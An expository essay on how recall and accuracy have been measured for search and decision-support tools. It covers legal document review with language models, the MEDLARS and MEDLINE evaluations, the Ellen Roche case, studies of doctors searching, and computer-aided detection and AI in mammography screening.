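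Cormack, Grossman and colleagues wrote in *Unbiased Validation of Technology-Assisted Review for eDiscovery* (2024) that the judgments used for validation in real lawsuits are seldom independent. In litigation over the collapse of an insurance company, they built blind checks into the review itself and found technology-assisted review at least as effective as manual review. The comparison came from a real case and was better designed than the 2009 test had allowed, though two of the researchers had invented the newer version of the method.

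### Language models as document reviewers

A language model can work without the lawyers' coded examples. A lawyer pastes in the request for documents, perhaps with some background on the case, and asks the model whether each document is relevant. The lawyer can also train the model further on coded documents, which makes the procedure more like the older kind of technology-assisted review. The main danger is that the model may leave out important documents. Fabricated citations, which have embarrassed lawyers elsewhere, are less of a concern here because the model is sorting documents that exist.

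Grossman, Cormack and Baron reviewed the evidence in a 2024 article and found no study showing that language models reviewed documents better than established methods. One 2023 experiment used Legal Track documents, most of which the organizers had already picked out as relevant, so its scores were weak evidence of how well a model would find a few relevant documents among millions. In a 2024 study by the software company Relativity, a model had higher recall and lower precision than people doing a first reading, but the study didn't compare it with technology-assisted review. In a third study, a model given extra training on coded documents performed about as well as logistic regression, a much older and simpler statistical method.

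Two of the article's three authors had a competing method, but they were asking language models to pass the kind of test that their method had passed. Their technical objections were also sound. Small changes in the wording of an instruction can change a model's answers, so a score applies only to the model and instruction tested. Models may have been trained on old test collections, so a high score could partly reflect memory. The models in these studies date from 2024 or earlier, and those on sale in 2026 are far stronger, so the old scores do not show the most a current model can do. But a current model's recall on a new set of documents cannot be inferred from its success elsewhere.

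Lawyers can validate a language model's work with a sample without knowing how the software works, and the *Broiler Chicken* court applied the same test to review by people. Nothing in the arithmetic of sampling supports the suggestion, made by some lawyers and vendors, that language models make elaborate validation unnecessary. American lawyers have the same duty to make a reasonable search whichever tool they use, but no general rule requires them to draw a sample of a particular size or reach a particular recall. Parties often settle these questions privately, so public records are a poor guide to how often anyone tests a language model this way.

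The cheapest way to run the test would be to have the model the company already pays for read the validation sample too, but that would make the result unreliable. In the example above, the model rejected the 20 relevant documents, and it would probably reject most of them again for the same reasons. If it rejected all 20 again, the company would report recall of 100%.

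## Doctors and the computerized medical literature

Lawyers had used computer search for years before anyone outside the companies that sold it measured what it missed, but doctors had such a measurement almost from the start. In the 1960s the National Library of Medicine began printing *Index Medicus* with a computer system called MEDLARS (Medical Literature Analysis and Retrieval System), which could also search the library's records at the request of an individual doctor or researcher. Within a few years the information scientist Wilfrid Lancaster had tested the search service, and the library published his results.

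### Lancaster's test of MEDLARS

Researchers at Cranfield, an aeronautics college in England, had already measured recall and precision in laboratory experiments, the second of which used only about 1,400 papers. According to Rapp's *Excellence in Evaluation* (2008), Lancaster was the first to apply the two measures to a large database in everyday use. That database, MEDLARS, held some 700,000 records. Someone who wanted a search described the problem in writing, a trained searcher translated the request into the indexers' subject headings, and the computer printed a list of articles.

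In 1966 and 1967 Lancaster collected about 300 real requests and had the people who sent them judge the results. He used their judgments to calculate precision, but he could not read 700,000 records to calculate recall. *Failure Analysis in Document Retrieval Systems*, a review of research on failed searches, describes how he estimated it. For each request he gathered relevant articles that had been found without MEDLARS. The requester already knew some of them, and librarians found others in indexes that the National Library of Medicine had not produced. He checked how many of these articles the MEDLARS search had also found. If it had found four out of six, he estimated its recall at two-thirds.

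Six articles are too few to measure one search well, but random errors tend to even out over 299 searches. A bias in how the articles were chosen would remain. Researchers and librarians may already know mostly the prominent articles, which are perhaps easier to find by any method. If so, the true recall was lower than Lancaster's estimate.

*Evaluation of the MEDLARS demand search service* (Lancaster, 1968) reported average recall of 58% and average precision of 50%. If 50 articles in the database were relevant to a doctor's question, a search with average scores would have listed 58 articles, 29 of them relevant, and missed the other 21 relevant ones. A doctor who read that list would have noticed that half of it was useless. The lawyers in the STAIRS test got much higher precision but far lower recall. Anyone who compared the two systems by looking at the results would probably have preferred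 STAIRS, even though it missed a larger share of the relevant documents.

Lancaster also looked for the cause of each miss by examining the article's full text, the headings the indexer had assigned, the request and the search the staff had written. Of 302 searches, 238 missed at least one article known to be relevant, and together they missed 797. Indexing contributed to 37% of these misses, and the way the staff wrote the search to 35%. Most of the others came from gaps in the list of headings or from misunderstandings between the requester and the service.

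A search could miss a relevant paper even when the indexer had been careful. Suppose a paper about a blood-pressure drug mentions in passing that two patients developed lung damage. The indexer reasonably files it under the drug and high blood pressure, so a later search for the drug and lung disease does not find it. An indexer has to guess what future readers will want to know, much as someone searching full text has to guess which words an author used.

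Lancaster recommended more subheadings and continual checks on the quality of indexing. He also wanted the library to publish its complete list of cross-references, which led from other terms to the official headings. In *Aftermath of an Evaluation* (1971), Lancaster described the steps the library had since taken to carry out his recommendations. In the same year he evaluated AIM-TWX, an early online version of the service that doctors could search themselves.

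The library probably found it easier to publish an average recall of 58% than IBM or West would have, because it was a government service with no competitor that might quote the figure in an advertisement.

### What users of MEDLINE could judge

MEDLINE, the online successor to MEDLARS, let doctors search without sending a request to the library's staff. Their opinions of it did not reliably reflect how well it worked. *Failure Analysis in Document Retrieval Systems* describes a 1977 survey by Renata Tagliacozzo in which some users called MEDLINE helpful even though their other answers showed they had not found it particularly useful.

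Tefko Saracevic and Paul Kantor tested the connection between satisfaction and performance in 1988. Forty people with real research questions took part, and nine professional searchers worked on each question in commercial databases. Saracevic and Kantor pooled everything the nine found and measured each searcher's recall against the relevant items in the pool. When users were highly satisfied, the odds of high precision were about two and a half times greater. High recall had no significant effect on satisfaction. As in Tenopir's study of business articles, Saracevic and Kantor could not count relevant items that all the searches had missed.

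In 1989 Sandra Wilson and colleagues interviewed health professionals about individual MEDLINE searches and compared their accounts with the computer's logs. One professional's search on a medical procedure found only records that showed it to be safe and missed those about patients who had died.

### The death of Ellen Roche

In June 2001 Ellen Roche, a healthy 24-year-old, died after volunteering for an asthma study at Johns Hopkins University. Researchers had asked her to inhale a chemical called hexamethonium, and her lungs and kidneys failed. Testing Treatments' *Could checking the evidence first have prevented a death?* reprints an account from later that year. According to that account, the *Baltimore Sun* concluded that the physician in charge, Alkis Togias, had made "a good-faith effort" to research the drug's adverse effects but had apparently consulted a limited number of sources.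 These included PubMed, the library's free website for searching MEDLINE, which then went back only to 1966. Articles from the 1950s had warned of lung damage, and later publications had cited them.

This failure differed from most of those Lancaster had traced, because no choice of words or headings could have retrieved an article that was not in the database. A researcher who knew about the cutoff could have followed the references in later articles or looked in printed indexes. The library also had a separate database, OLDMEDLINE, with records from roughly 1958 to 1965. In *1966 and all that*, a news report in *The Lancet*, McLellan (2001) noted that most librarians knew about it but many researchers might not. According to *Two deaths and two lessons* (2002), an editorial in the *Journal of Medical Ethics*, the reports that Johns Hopkins investigators found after the death dated from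 1953 to 1962, so even OLDMEDLINE would not have covered them all.

The more recent literature was also incomplete. Togias's study plan cited four reports in which 20 patients had inhaled hexamethonium without harm. His main evidence was a 1978 study from the University of California, San Francisco. In July 2001 the university announced that the 1978 researchers had not reported that two volunteers became ill. California Healthline's *UCSF 1978 Study Didn’t Report Outcomes in Research Similar to Johns Hopkins*, which summarizes a *New York Times* article, reports that one volunteer had a headache and withdrew, and that the researchers thought another drug in the study was probably responsible. The second went to an emergency room with chest tightness and shortness of breath, and doctors outside the study eventually decided that he probably had viral pneumonia.

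Homer Boushey, who helped run the 1978 study, said that regulations at the time did not require researchers to report events like the two illnesses. The doctors' reports had convinced him that hexamethonium was not the cause, but in 2001 he said he still did not know. Even a complete search for published articles would not have revealed the illnesses, because the published article did not mention them.

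The evidence of safety was also too thin to rule out even a fairly common danger, because it came from only 20 patients with no recorded problems. If a drug seriously harms 14% of the people who inhale it, there is still about a 1 in 20 chance that nobody in a group of 20 will be seriously harmed.

People disagreed about which gap mattered more. Togias's lawyer argued that if the 1978 researchers had reported a serious lung problem, the Hopkins study would probably never have taken place. The editorial in the *Journal of Medical Ethics* listed the unreported illnesses as the first major failing but considered the overlooked literature more important. It attributed the death to researchers' omissions rather than to malice or negligence. Nobody can know whether either piece of information alone would have stopped the study, but a search in 2001 could have found only the old reports.

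The federal office that protects research volunteers temporarily suspended human research at the university. McLellan reported that the office found that both the investigators and the university's ethics board, whose members had not designed the study, "failed to obtain published literature" on the known link between hexamethonium and lung damage.

### Older records and stricter searches

Sheldon Kotzin, the executive editor of MEDLINE, told *The Lancet* that the case had renewed interest in making OLDMEDLINE available through PubMed. The library had kept OLDMEDLINE separate because it had indexed the older articles to a different standard, with far fewer subject headings, headings that did not match current terms, and no abstracts. The library later added these records to PubMed, which now reaches back to the 1940s. An article from 1955 is still harder to find than one from 1995, because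 a search can match only the older article's title and a few headings.

Carol Jenkins, the president of the Medical Library Association, argued that the case showed the need for medical librarians' expertise. A librarian could have helped, since librarians were the people most likely to know how far back PubMed's coverage went.

Standards for research reports have also become more explicit about searching, for reasons well beyond the Hopkins case. The SPIRIT guidelines of 2013, which cover plans for clinical trials, ask researchers to summarize the relevant studies of a treatment's benefits and harms, including unpublished ones. The PRISMA guidelines of 2020 cover systematic reviews, which try to find and combine all the studies on a question. They ask reviewers to print their complete search strategies, including any limits, so that a reader can see, for example, that a search went back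 only to 1966 and ask what was published earlier.

### Do doctors answer questions better after searching?

Most doctors search for something more modest, such as whether one drug works better than another for the patient they are treating. *Net Improvement of Correct Answers to Therapy Questions After PubMed Searches* (McKibbon, Lokker and colleagues, 2013) cites a survey in which 81% of American doctors in 2007 used PubMed or another version of MEDLINE occasionally or often. Researchers have tested whether searching helps by asking people clinical questions, letting them search, and asking the same questions again. *Impact of a Search Engine on Clinical Decisions* (van der Vegt, Zuccon and colleagues, 2019) summarizes four earlier experiments of this kind. The table lists those four and the one by McKibbon and colleagues.

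| Who searched | What they searched | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 medical and nursing students | MEDLINE | 45% | 76% |
| 66 medical and nurse practitioner students | MEDLINE | 32% | 46% |
| 23 clinicians | Sources of their choice | 39% | 41% |
| 75 doctors and nurses | Six sources, including PubMed | 29% | 50% |
| 110 primary care doctors | PubMed | 50% | 60% |

The rows are a poor guide to which group searched best, because the questions and the time allowed differed so much. William Hersh and colleagues gave the 27 students an hour for three questions, some of them in the style of an exam. In Hersh's second experiment, the nursing students improved by only three percentage points. Johanna Westbrook and colleagues gave the 75 doctors and nurses about ten minutes per question, to imitate the pressure of a working day, and still found a large improvement.

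Ann McKibbon and Douglas Fridsma had 23 clinicians answer 46 questions with whatever online sources they preferred. The clinicians spent an average of 13 minutes on each question, but the number of right answers rose only from 18 before searching to 19 after. Five answers (about 11%) went from right to wrong, so six others must have gone from wrong to right.

The PubMed experiment shows the same two movements on a larger scale. McKibbon and colleagues wrote 14 yes-or-no questions about treatment and took the correct answers from recent systematic reviews. One asked whether patients with asthma should double their usual dose of inhaled steroids when an attack begins, and the correct answer was no. After answering all 14, each doctor searched PubMed for answers to four of them, normally two they had got right and two they had got wrong, without being told which were which. The doctors then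 answered all 14 again.

In 440 searches, doctors corrected 84 wrong answers and changed 41 right answers, about 9% of the searches, to wrong ones. The share of correct answers rose from 50% to 60%. But the starting figure was 50% because of how the researchers picked the questions. On the full set, the doctors had been right 62.3% of the time. Doctors who searched on every question would therefore have had fewer wrong answers to correct and more right answers that they might change to wrong ones.

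The published counts allow a rough estimate of the difference. After a search, doctors kept 81.5% of their right answers and corrected 38.5% of their wrong ones. If those rates held for all the questions:

Right after searching = (62.3% × 81.5%) + (37.7% × 38.5%) = about 65%

The gain would be three points instead of ten. At the same rates, a doctor who was already right a little more than two-thirds of the time would gain nothing by searching for every answer. But doctors don't search for every answer. They presumably search when they are unsure, and if they are more often wrong in those cases, they will gain more than this estimate suggests.

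Doctors also changed their answers to questions they did not look up, and 4.0% of all those answers went from right to wrong. More of those answers had been right to begin with, so a fairer comparison includes only answers that were right at first. Doctors changed about 6% of these to wrong answers without a search, and about 18% with one. Part of that difference may come from the experiment itself, because a doctor who is told to look something up may suspect that the first answer was mistaken.

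Half of the searches went through Clinical Queries, a PubMed filter designed to select well-conducted studies. In earlier tests, its treatment filter had retrieved 93% of the sound studies and excluded 97% of the others. Yet it made no detectable difference to the doctors' answers. Those who used it finished with 59.1% right, compared with 61.4% for those who used ordinary PubMed. The experiment included fewer than half the planned searches, so it may have been too small to detect a modest effect.

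The doctors' choice of articles suggests another explanation. McKibbon and colleagues asked them to pick the three articles that best supported each answer. Fewer than half of the original studies they picked, and only a third of the reviews, met the researchers' standards for sound methods. These doctors regularly rated medical research for a McMaster University project, so they were probably better at judging studies than most doctors. A filter can show a doctor good studies, but the doctor may still choose a weak one or misread what they choose.

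### Confidence in wrong answers

A wrong answer is less dangerous if the doctor doubts it and asks a colleague. Cook, Enders and colleagues (2014) measured confidence as well as accuracy in *Speed and Accuracy of a Point of Care Web-Based Knowledge Resource*. They gave 59 clinicians at the Mayo Clinic and an affiliated practice two heart cases with one question each. The clinicians used AskMayoExpert, a collection of short answers written and reviewed by Mayo specialists, for one case and any other website they liked for the other.

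With websites of their own choice, the clinicians were right about half the time. On the first case, 11 were confident in their answers, and six of those were wrong. On the second, seven of the 20 confident clinicians were wrong. Across both cases, 42% of the confident answers were wrong, compared with 12% (six of 50) when clinicians used AskMayoExpert.

The comparison was probably biased toward AskMayoExpert. Its developers ran the experiment, and they acknowledged that they might have unintentionally chosen questions that suited it. Everyone they invited had used it before. The result for the other websites is more informative, because the clinicians were free to use whatever they expected to work. Most of them said they normally used UpToDate, a commercial reference written by experts, and many also used PubMed and Google. Nobody recorded which sites they visited during the test.

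Confidence can rise even when a search has not helped. In *Relationship between diagnostic accuracy and self-confidence among medical students*, Yanagita, Ishizuka and colleagues (2025) had 48 Japanese students diagnose ten written cases, first unaided and then with Google. Correct diagnoses rose from 63.6% to 76.2%, and average confidence rose from 4.9 to 5.9 on a scale from one to seven. Confidence rose by 1.2 points when students were wrong both times, compared with 0.87 points when they were right both times.

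Students who were wrong may have started out less sure, which would have left more room for their confidence to grow. No group reconsidered the cases without searching, so some of the increase may have had nothing to do with Google. Still, the students who were wrong both times were more certain of their mistake after reading. McKibbon and colleagues describe an earlier experiment with a similar result, in which 33 emergency medicine residents gave more right answers and slightly more wrong ones after searching Google, and became dramatically more confident.

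A medical student who searches for a suspected disease by name can easily find support for a wrong diagnosis. The results will describe that disease, and some of the patient's symptoms will probably match. Pages about the correct disease won't appear, because the student didn't search for it.

### From lists of articles to finished answers

Doctors often have too little time to search. In three American studies cited by van der Vegt and colleagues, clinicians left 45% to 70% of their questions about patients unanswered. When they did search, many wanted something shorter than a journal article. In an 18-month study at a Dutch hospital, 70 clinicians chose UpToDate over PubMed 78% of the time and spent an average of less than five minutes on each question.

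A doctor who reads UpToDate relies on its editors to find the studies, judge them and decide what they mean. This is sensible if the editors do it well, and it gives them authority similar to what West's editors had over lawyers. AI literature tools use a language model to do similar work on request. The doctor types a question, and the program retrieves articles and writes an answer with references. OpenEvidence, an American company that makes one of these tools, said in July 2025 that more than 40% of the country's doctors used it daily. That is the company's own figure, and use can grow quickly whether or not the answers are right.

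When a written answer includes references, a doctor can open each cited article and see whether it supports the statement, which takes much less time than finding the article. But checking the references does not reveal what the program failed to retrieve. A program limited to articles published since 1966 could have written a fluent summary of the evidence on inhaled hexamethonium that accurately cited four real reports on 20 unharmed patients but left out every warning from the 1950s.

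A hospital therefore needs to know more than an AI tool's score on a set of medical questions. McKibbon's experiment is a better model for testing because it counted both the wrong answers that doctors corrected and the right ones they abandoned. A similar test of an AI tool would also have to record doctors' confidence, since a well-written paragraph may reassure them more than a list of 20 titles. Researchers have begun to measure part of this effect by deliberately giving doctors wrong AI advice.

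### Who doctors think is responsible

In *It's still 100% on me*, Mansi, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked 19 American physicians how they would use an AI program that recommended drugs and doses. Each physician played the doctor in charge of a patient at a large hospital and worked with a mock-up of the program. The program raised the same legal question as a literature tool would, since a doctor would be acting on a computer's reading of the evidence. The physicians felt responsible for their patients, their colleagues and their hospitals. They also said that uncertainty about their legal liability would lead them to avoid the program's recommendations.

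Their worry has a basis in American law, which requires doctors to give patients treatment that meets professional standards. In a malpractice case, lawyers can use medical records, professional guidelines and expert testimony to argue that a doctor fell short. A doctor who follows a program's advice against a guideline may have to justify that decision in court, perhaps without being able to explain how the program reached its advice. Mansi and colleagues note that some medical groups and legal experts have warned doctors against AI tools for this reason. They also describe concerns that developers are shifting the work of keeping patients safe onto doctors, and that tools that score well on standard tests sometimes perform poorly in clinics.

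Nineteen interviews about an imaginary patient suggest that fear of liability is a crude protection against over-reliance. It gives doctors a reason to distrust all of a program's recommendations, including the correct ones, but doesn't help them tell which are wrong. A doctor who ignores a correct warning about a dose because the law is unclear relies on the program too little, and the patient may be harmed as a result. The interviews cannot show how often doctors reject a program's advice in practice, or how courts will treat doctors who accept it.

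## Computer-aided detection in mammography

Radiologists have had computer advice on screening mammograms since the late 1990s, and researchers have recorded what happened to hundreds of thousands of the patients. A screening mammogram is an X-ray examination of a woman without symptoms, usually with two pictures of each breast. The radiologist looks for small masses and specks of calcium, either of which can be a sign of cancer, and decides whether to call the woman back for more tests. Only four or five examinations in 1,000 lead to a cancer diagnosis, so a radiologist can easily read 100 in a row without seeing a cancer.

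### A second look at the film

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States, approved the first program to help read mammograms, R2 Technology's ImageChecker, on June 26, 1998, according to the FDA's *Premarket Approval (PMA)* record. ImageChecker scanned the X-ray film with a laser and marked areas that resembled a mass or a cluster of calcium specks. Such software became known as computer-aided detection, or CAD.

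The FDA (1998) explained that the radiologist would first read the film in the usual way, then switch on the software's marks and look again at those places. A mark could lead the radiologist to call back another woman, possibly for a false alarm, but a missing mark was no reason to dismiss something the radiologist had already noticed. The software therefore could not cause missed cancers as long as radiologists followed these instructions.

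The evidence for approval came from R2's own studies of more than 40,000 mammograms. According to FDA, the device raised radiologists' detection rate from about 80 of every 100 cancers to almost 88. R2's sales claims went further. Diagnostic Imaging's *R2 garners PMA approval from FDA for ImageChecker CAD workstation* (1998) reported the company's estimate that radiologists overlooked as many as 15% of breast cancers and that ImageChecker detected up to 85% of those. R2 later claimed that for every 100,000 cancers found by screening, the device could lead to early detection of 30,500 more. In February 2002 FDA approved a more modest version of this claim, according to beudamed's *P970058 S012*, a copy of the agency's record. The approved claim was that the device could lead to earlier detection of up to 23.4% of cancers, and it applied only to women who had had another mammogram 9 to 24 months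 before.

Researchers often tested the software on old films. In *Improvement in sensitivity of screening mammography with computer-aided detection*, Brem and colleagues (2003) collected 377 mammograms that radiologists had read as normal or benign 9 to 24 months before the women were diagnosed with cancer. Three radiologists reviewed the films, and in 177 films the area they thought needed more tests was exactly where the cancer later appeared. The researchers counted these as missed cancers that the software might have caught.

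In 2004 the Radiological Society of North America publicized a similar study under the headline *Computers Significantly Increase Breast Cancer Detection Rate*. Used retrospectively, the software had marked 71% of the cancers that two readers had missed. Treating that figure as a detection rate assumes that a busy radiologist would have noticed each mark, believed it and called the woman back.

Other experiments tested radiologists using the software. Ciatto and colleagues (2003), in *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, gave 19 radiologists 120 cases, including 31 with cancers that earlier readers had missed. The radiologists identified the cancer in 42% of their readings of those 31 cases with the software, compared with 32% without it. They also called back 24% of the women without cancer, compared with 17%. *Who could benefit the most from using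 a computer-aided detection system*, a later test on 100 sets of images, reported that the share of cancers found rose from 81% to 84% among breast specialists and from 75% to 78% among trainees.

These gains were real, but more than a quarter of the cases in each experiment contained cancer, compared with about one in 200 in a clinic.

### How Medicare's payment changed adoption

ImageChecker's list price was $179,500. Edward Sickles, chief of breast imaging at the University of California, San Francisco, told Diagnostic Imaging that it was "measurably better than nothing, but not as good as another radiologist". Most clinics seem to have decided that it was not worth the price. In 2001, three years after approval, American radiologists used computer-aided detection for less than 5% of screening mammograms (Lehman, Wellman et al., 2015, *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography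 With and Without Computer-Aided Detection*).

Medicare, the federal insurance program for older people, then began to pay extra for computer-aided detection. Accounts differ on the year because the payment came in two steps. In December 2000, Congress passed a law that added a temporary supplement from April 2001, and Medicare's regular fee schedule covered the software from January 2002. By 2008, radiologists used it for 74% of screening mammograms in the Medicare population.

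With an extra payment of, say, $15 per examination, a clinic would earn back the machine's list price after about 12,000 mammograms. Mun, Wong and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence for the Future Radiology Diagnostic Service*, describe the higher fee as a response to a shortage of radiologists, which they blame on low payment for reading mammograms. Payment was probably not the only cause of the sharp rise in use after 2001, because clinics were also starting to replace film with digital images, which the software could analyze without a scanner. But the rise did not follow any new proof that clinics with the software found more cancers.

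### What happened in ordinary clinics

In 2007, Joshua Fenton of the University of California, Davis, and his colleagues published a study of computer-aided detection in everyday use. They linked the mammograms of 222,135 women at 43 clinics in three states to cancer registries, which showed who developed breast cancer within a year. Seven of the clinics had installed ImageChecker between 1998 and 2002, so the researchers could compare results before and after.

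Radiologists at those seven clinics called back 31% more women after installation, and biopsies rose by about 20%. The number of cancers found per 1,000 mammograms hardly changed. Fenton and his colleagues estimated that for each additional cancer the software helped find, about 157 more women would be called back and 15 more would have a biopsy. But only 156 women with cancer had mammograms at these clinics after installation, too few to show whether radiologists were missing a smaller share of cancers.

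A second, much larger study, *Effectiveness of Computer-Aided Detection in Community Mammography Practice* (Fenton, Abraham and colleagues, 2011), analyzed more than 1.6 million film mammograms of 684,956 women at 90 clinics, 25 of which had adopted the software. Using the software was again associated with more false alarms. Radiologists who used it did not find more invasive cancers, or find them when they were smaller or at an earlier stage. MDedge's *CAD Software Does Not Improve Mammogram Accuracy* noted that one of the researchers held stock options in Hologic, a maker of such software, so at least that financial interest would have favored a better result for the software.

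By then clinics were switching to digital mammography, so the earlier results might no longer apply. Defenders of the software could also say that radiologists in the studies were still learning to use it. Lehman and colleagues tested both possibilities with 625,625 digital mammograms of 323,973 women from 2003 to 2009. The 271 radiologists who read them had used the software on about four-fifths of the mammograms. The table compares Lehman's results with those from Fenton's seven clinics. The first row shows sensitivity, which is equivalent to recall in a document search.

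| | Film, before software | Film, after | Digital, without software | Digital, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of cancers found | 80.4% | 84.0% | 87.3% | 85.3% |
| Share of healthy women correctly cleared | 90.2% | 87.2% | 91.4% | 91.6% |
| Share of examinations leading to a call-back | 10.1% | 13.2% | 9.1% | 8.7% |
| Cancers found per 1,000 examinations | 4.15 | 4.20 | 4.1 | 4.1 |

There were far too many extra false alarms at Fenton's clinics to be due to chance, but none of the other differences in the table was statistically significant. Leaving out each radiologist's first year with the software made no difference to Lehman's results.

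Lehman and colleagues found somewhat more cases of ductal carcinoma in situ with the software than without it (1.2 per 1,000 examinations, compared with 0.9). In this condition, the abnormal cells are still confined to a milk duct, and they often show up as calcium specks, which the software was good at marking. Finding it early may prevent an invasive cancer, but some cases would never have become dangerous, so a higher count is not clearly a benefit.

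The share of cancers found can understate what a tool adds. Suppose doctors learn of 100 cancers within a year of screening, and radiologists had found 80 of them. If the software helps radiologists find eight more that would otherwise have surfaced years later, they have found 88 of 108. That is a tenth more cancers, but the share rises only from 80% to 81%. Such an effect would also have raised the number of cancers found per 1,000 examinations by a tenth, which did not happen in either study.

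These studies were not randomized, and clinics that bought the software may have differed from those that didn't in ways the researchers could not measure. Radiologists may also have used it more for difficult cases. Still, if the software had helped radiologists find eight more cancers for every 80 they detected without it, as the FDA's announcement suggested, studies of this size should have shown some sign of it.

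### The British trial

A randomized trial had given a more favorable result. In Britain two people normally read each mammogram. *Single Reading with Computer-Aided Detection for Screening Mammography* (Gilbert, Astley and colleagues, 2008) tested whether one reader with the software could do as well. The researchers enrolled 31,057 women at three English centers and had most of the mammograms read both ways. Two readers found 199 of 227 cancers, and one reader with the software found 198. The single readers called back slightly more women, 3.9% compared with 3.4%.

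That was good news for a health service short of radiologists, but most American clinics had only one reader to begin with. They needed to know whether that reader did better with the software than without it, but the trial had no group of women whose mammograms one person read unaided. The trial did suggest indirectly that the software helped, because two readers generally find more cancers than one. If so, English readers got more out of it than American radiologists did. The English readers specialized in screening and read far more mammograms a year than most American radiologists, which may have made them better at dismissing false marks. Four years later, Azavedo, Zackrisson and colleagues (2012), in *Is single reading with computer-aided detection (CAD) as good as double reading*, reviewed the research and found too little sound evidence to answer that question.

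### One useful mark in 2,000

The number of false marks explains much of the difference between the software's results in the laboratory and in the clinic. Suppose 1,000 women have mammograms and five have a cancer that is visible on the film. The radiologist sees four of them unaided, and the software marks the fifth. Lehman and colleagues treat this gain of one cancer per 1,000 women as the most optimistic reading of the research. The software also puts an average of two false marks on each examination, or about 2,000 across the whole group.

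False marks = 1,000 × 2 = 2,000

Marks that reveal a cancer the radiologist missed = 1

So only about one mark in 2,000 is useful, leaving aside marks on the four cancers the radiologist had already seen. The figure would be one in 1,000 with one false mark per examination, and one in 4,000 with four.

A radiologist who dismissed all these marks without looking would be right 99.95% of the time. One who examined them all and correctly dismissed 99% of the false ones would still accept 20 false marks for each cancer, and might call back 20 healthy women to find it. In Ciatto's experiment, the software made 340 marks and pointed to 16 cancers, or about one for every 21 marks, so those radiologists had a much better reason to take a mark seriously.

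The three American studies fit the idea that radiologists at first acted on too many marks and later learned to ignore most of them. Call-backs rose at the seven clinics in Fenton's study but not in Lehman's later data. Lehman and colleagues also cite a large experiment with digital mammograms in which the marks did not influence radiologists' decisions overall. But the studies covered different clinics and software versions, so other explanations are possible.

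### Cancers without a mark

Radiologists can ignore most marks and still be reassured when there are none. Lehman and colleagues describe a 2006 experiment by Stephen Taplin and others on cancers that were visible on the film but contained no calcium. Radiologists were significantly less likely to judge these abnormal when the software had left them unmarked. This is a form of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine over one's own evidence. The instructions to read the film first should have prevented it, but a radiologist who knows the marks are coming may look less carefully the first time, or drop a faint suspicion when no mark appears.

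The danger depends on how many cancers the software leaves unmarked. In Ciatto's experiment it failed to mark 15 of the 31, though these were difficult cases that earlier readers had also missed.

Lehman and colleagues found a possible sign of the same effect in practice. Of the 271 radiologists, 107 had read some mammograms with the software and some without. These radiologists found 83.3% of cancers with it and 89.6% without it, a statistically significant difference. The researchers urged caution, since this was a subgroup and half of these radiologists had used the software for at least 93% of their examinations. They had therefore read relatively few mammograms without it, and those may have been easier.

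No radiologist could have learned any of this from experience. Someone who reads 2,000 screening mammograms a year will find about eight cancers, and one or two more will surface before the next screening. If the software lowered the share of cancers found by two percentage points, that person would miss one more cancer about every five years. They would much more easily remember a cancer that they had overlooked and the software had marked. Fenton and his colleagues calculated in 2007 that a study would need about 750,000 mammograms, half of them read with the software, to have high statistical power to measure its effect on the share of cancers found.

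### Ten years from the first warning to a change in payment

Fenton's 2007 results did not persuade the profession. In *NEJM study pans CAD, draws attention and criticism*, Ridley wrote that they were sure to unsettle the mammography community, which had seen years of promising research and anecdotes. A year later, in *Study finds that CAD improves mammography's sensitivity*, Yee reported on new research in which CAD increased cancer detection with only a small rise in call-backs. In *Computer-Aided Detection of Breast Cancer*, Muralidhar, Haygood and colleagues (2008) acknowledged the dispute but predicted that the software would become increasingly important.

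In the clinics that Lehman and colleagues studied, 83% of screening mammograms in 2012 were digital examinations read with computer-aided detection (CAD) software. Medicare was then paying roughly $7 for each use, and many private insurers were paying more than $20. Lehman and colleagues estimated the total at over $400 million a year. In a commentary on their study, *Rescind Medicare coverage of CAD*, Fenton urged Congress to stop the payments. He also wanted society to hold back broad investment in new medical technologies until large studies had shown that they worked in practice.

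*Artificial Intelligence Applications in Breast Imaging* (Taylor, Monga and colleagues, 2023) reports that radiologists used computer-aided detection for 92% of American screening mammograms in 2016. In January 2017, more than 18 years after the software was approved and ten years after Fenton's first study, new billing codes included it in the fee for the mammogram, so clinics no longer earned more by using it. Clinics that already owned the software still had little reason to switch it off.

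In February 2020, the FDA moved these programs into a category that normally requires less evidence for approval. But the rule, as reproduced on Innolitics' *M1000 IMAGECHECKER (P970058)* page, requires a manufacturer to show that a program improves readers' performance in the population it is meant for. A manufacturer can meet that requirement with a laboratory experiment with radiologists, the same kind of experiment that had made the older software look useful.

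### Trials of newer AI

Most older programs searched for features that engineers had chosen. Newer ones use deep learning, in which a program learns which features matter from a very large number of mammograms with known outcomes. Taylor and colleagues describe a test on American and British mammograms in which one such program had fewer false alarms and missed fewer cancers than the original radiologists. They also describe programs that did worse at a new hospital or on a newer type of image. In 2023 they cited a review that had found no prospective study of accuracy in screening practice, so the evidence looked much like the evidence for ImageChecker in 1998.

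Results from prospective studies began to appear that year. In Stockholm, Karin Dembrower and colleagues had two radiologists and an AI program each read the mammograms of 55,581 women. One radiologist and the program together detected 261 cancers, compared with 250 for the two radiologists.

The Swedish MASAI trial, led by Kristina Lång of Lund University, randomly assigned about 106,000 women to screening with or without AI in 2021 and 2022. For the half without AI, two radiologists read each mammogram. For the other half, a program first scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for its risk of showing cancer. Two radiologists then read those that scored 10, and one radiologist read the rest. The program marked suspicious areas only on mammograms that scored 8 or more, so most had no marks.

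Radiologists found 338 cancers in the AI group, or 6.4 per 1,000 women, compared with 262, or 5.0 per 1,000, in the other group. About 1.5% of women in each group had a false alarm. Radiologists also did 44% fewer readings in the AI group.

Unlike the company studies of the 1990s, the trial also followed the women for two years to count the cancers that appeared between screenings. There were 82 in the AI group and 93 in the other, according to results published in January 2026. That was enough to show that AI-supported reading was not appreciably worse than two radiologists, but the difference of 11 could easily be due to chance. It is also much smaller than the 76 additional cancers found at screening, so most of those 76 would probably not have caused symptoms within two years. Some may have been dangerous cancers caught early, and others harmless. Twenty-three of the 76 were carcinomas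 in situ. Later rounds of screening should help show how many were worth finding, since early detection ought to leave fewer cancers to find next time.

In 2025, Nora Eisemann and colleagues published a study of AI in routine screening of 463,094 women in Germany. The study was not randomized, and radiologists chose whether to use the program for each examination. They found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with the program and 5.7 without it, and called back about the same share of women in both groups.

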